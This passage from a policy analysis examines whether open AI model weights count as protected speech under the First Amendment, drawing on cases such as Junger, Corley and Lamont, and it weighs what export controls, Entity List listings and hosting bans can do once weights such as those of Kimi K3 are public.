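### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment may limit what Congress can do about open weights, because American courts have held that computer code can be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online. The order targeted what the program did, so the government needed only to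 show a substantial interest and to avoid restricting much more speech than necessary.

Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code does. People don't write them line by line or read them to learn an idea, and most who download them want to run the model. But researchers do study weights directly, and publishing them lets others check scientific results. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects weights.

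If courts followed *Corley*, a duty to test a model's hacking ability before publication would have a good chance of surviving, because it would apply regardless of the opinions the model expressed. A duty to get permission would be more vulnerable, because courts are suspicious of systems in which officials approve publications in advance. They expect such systems to provide quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. The Senate draft allows an appeal to a federal court, which would help, but the government would also need to decide within a fixed time.

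Open developers have a free-speech argument that sellers of closed services can't make as easily, since publishing a file looks more like speech than running a commercial service does. The argument doesn't mean Congress must exempt them, but it would favour a narrow test with a deadline for the regulator's decision over a broad power to refuse a release. DeepSeek's papers on training methods would have much stronger protection than its weights, so a law could more easily delay a dangerous model than stop the spread of the research behind it.

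A ban on Chinese weights would also be a problem because Americans have some right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. Congress has also barred presidents from using their emergency economic powers to block imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied on this restriction to halt an attempt to ban TikTok. Moonshot's customers could argue that weights are informational materials too, though a court might consider them more like a machine.

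### What export controls can do once weights are public

American export rules generally do not apply to software and technology already published for anyone to share. Even without this exclusion, controls on open models would be hard to enforce. The Commerce Department could take Fable and Mythos offline because Anthropic could switch them off, but no order to Moonshot or Hugging Face could have disabled every copy of Kimi K3.

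Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The possible measures differ in when they can have an effect:

| Measure | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips | Can delay training | Can limit how many people run the largest models |
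| Controls on exporting weights | Can stop a domestic developer from publishing | Almost none |
| Entity List | Can cut a foreign developer's supplies | May discourage business customers |
| Ban on hosting | None | Removes the easiest access for domestic users |

The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a listed company. Axios describes a listing as a way to cut off American access to a Chinese model without a licence, but a business that already had the weights would not need to send Moonshot anything to run them. A listing might still deter customers and make it harder for Moonshot to improve the next model.

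MacCarthy thinks a ban on a dangerous open model would do more than critics expect, because most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or rent the model from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. This argument is convincing for casual users and for very large models that few people can run at home, but less convincing for criminal groups that can rent servers abroad and for small models that fit on a laptop. The ban would also first affect users it isn't aimed at, such as hospitals, because they would comply immediately.

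MacCarthy would make safety testing a condition of access to the American market for all foreign models, open or closed. The US government could then offer that access in talks with China, whereas under the August framework it asks for nothing in return. The offer would matter somewhat to companies that earn money from American customers, but less to a developer that gives its weights away and earns little in the United States. It would not affect copies already in circulation.
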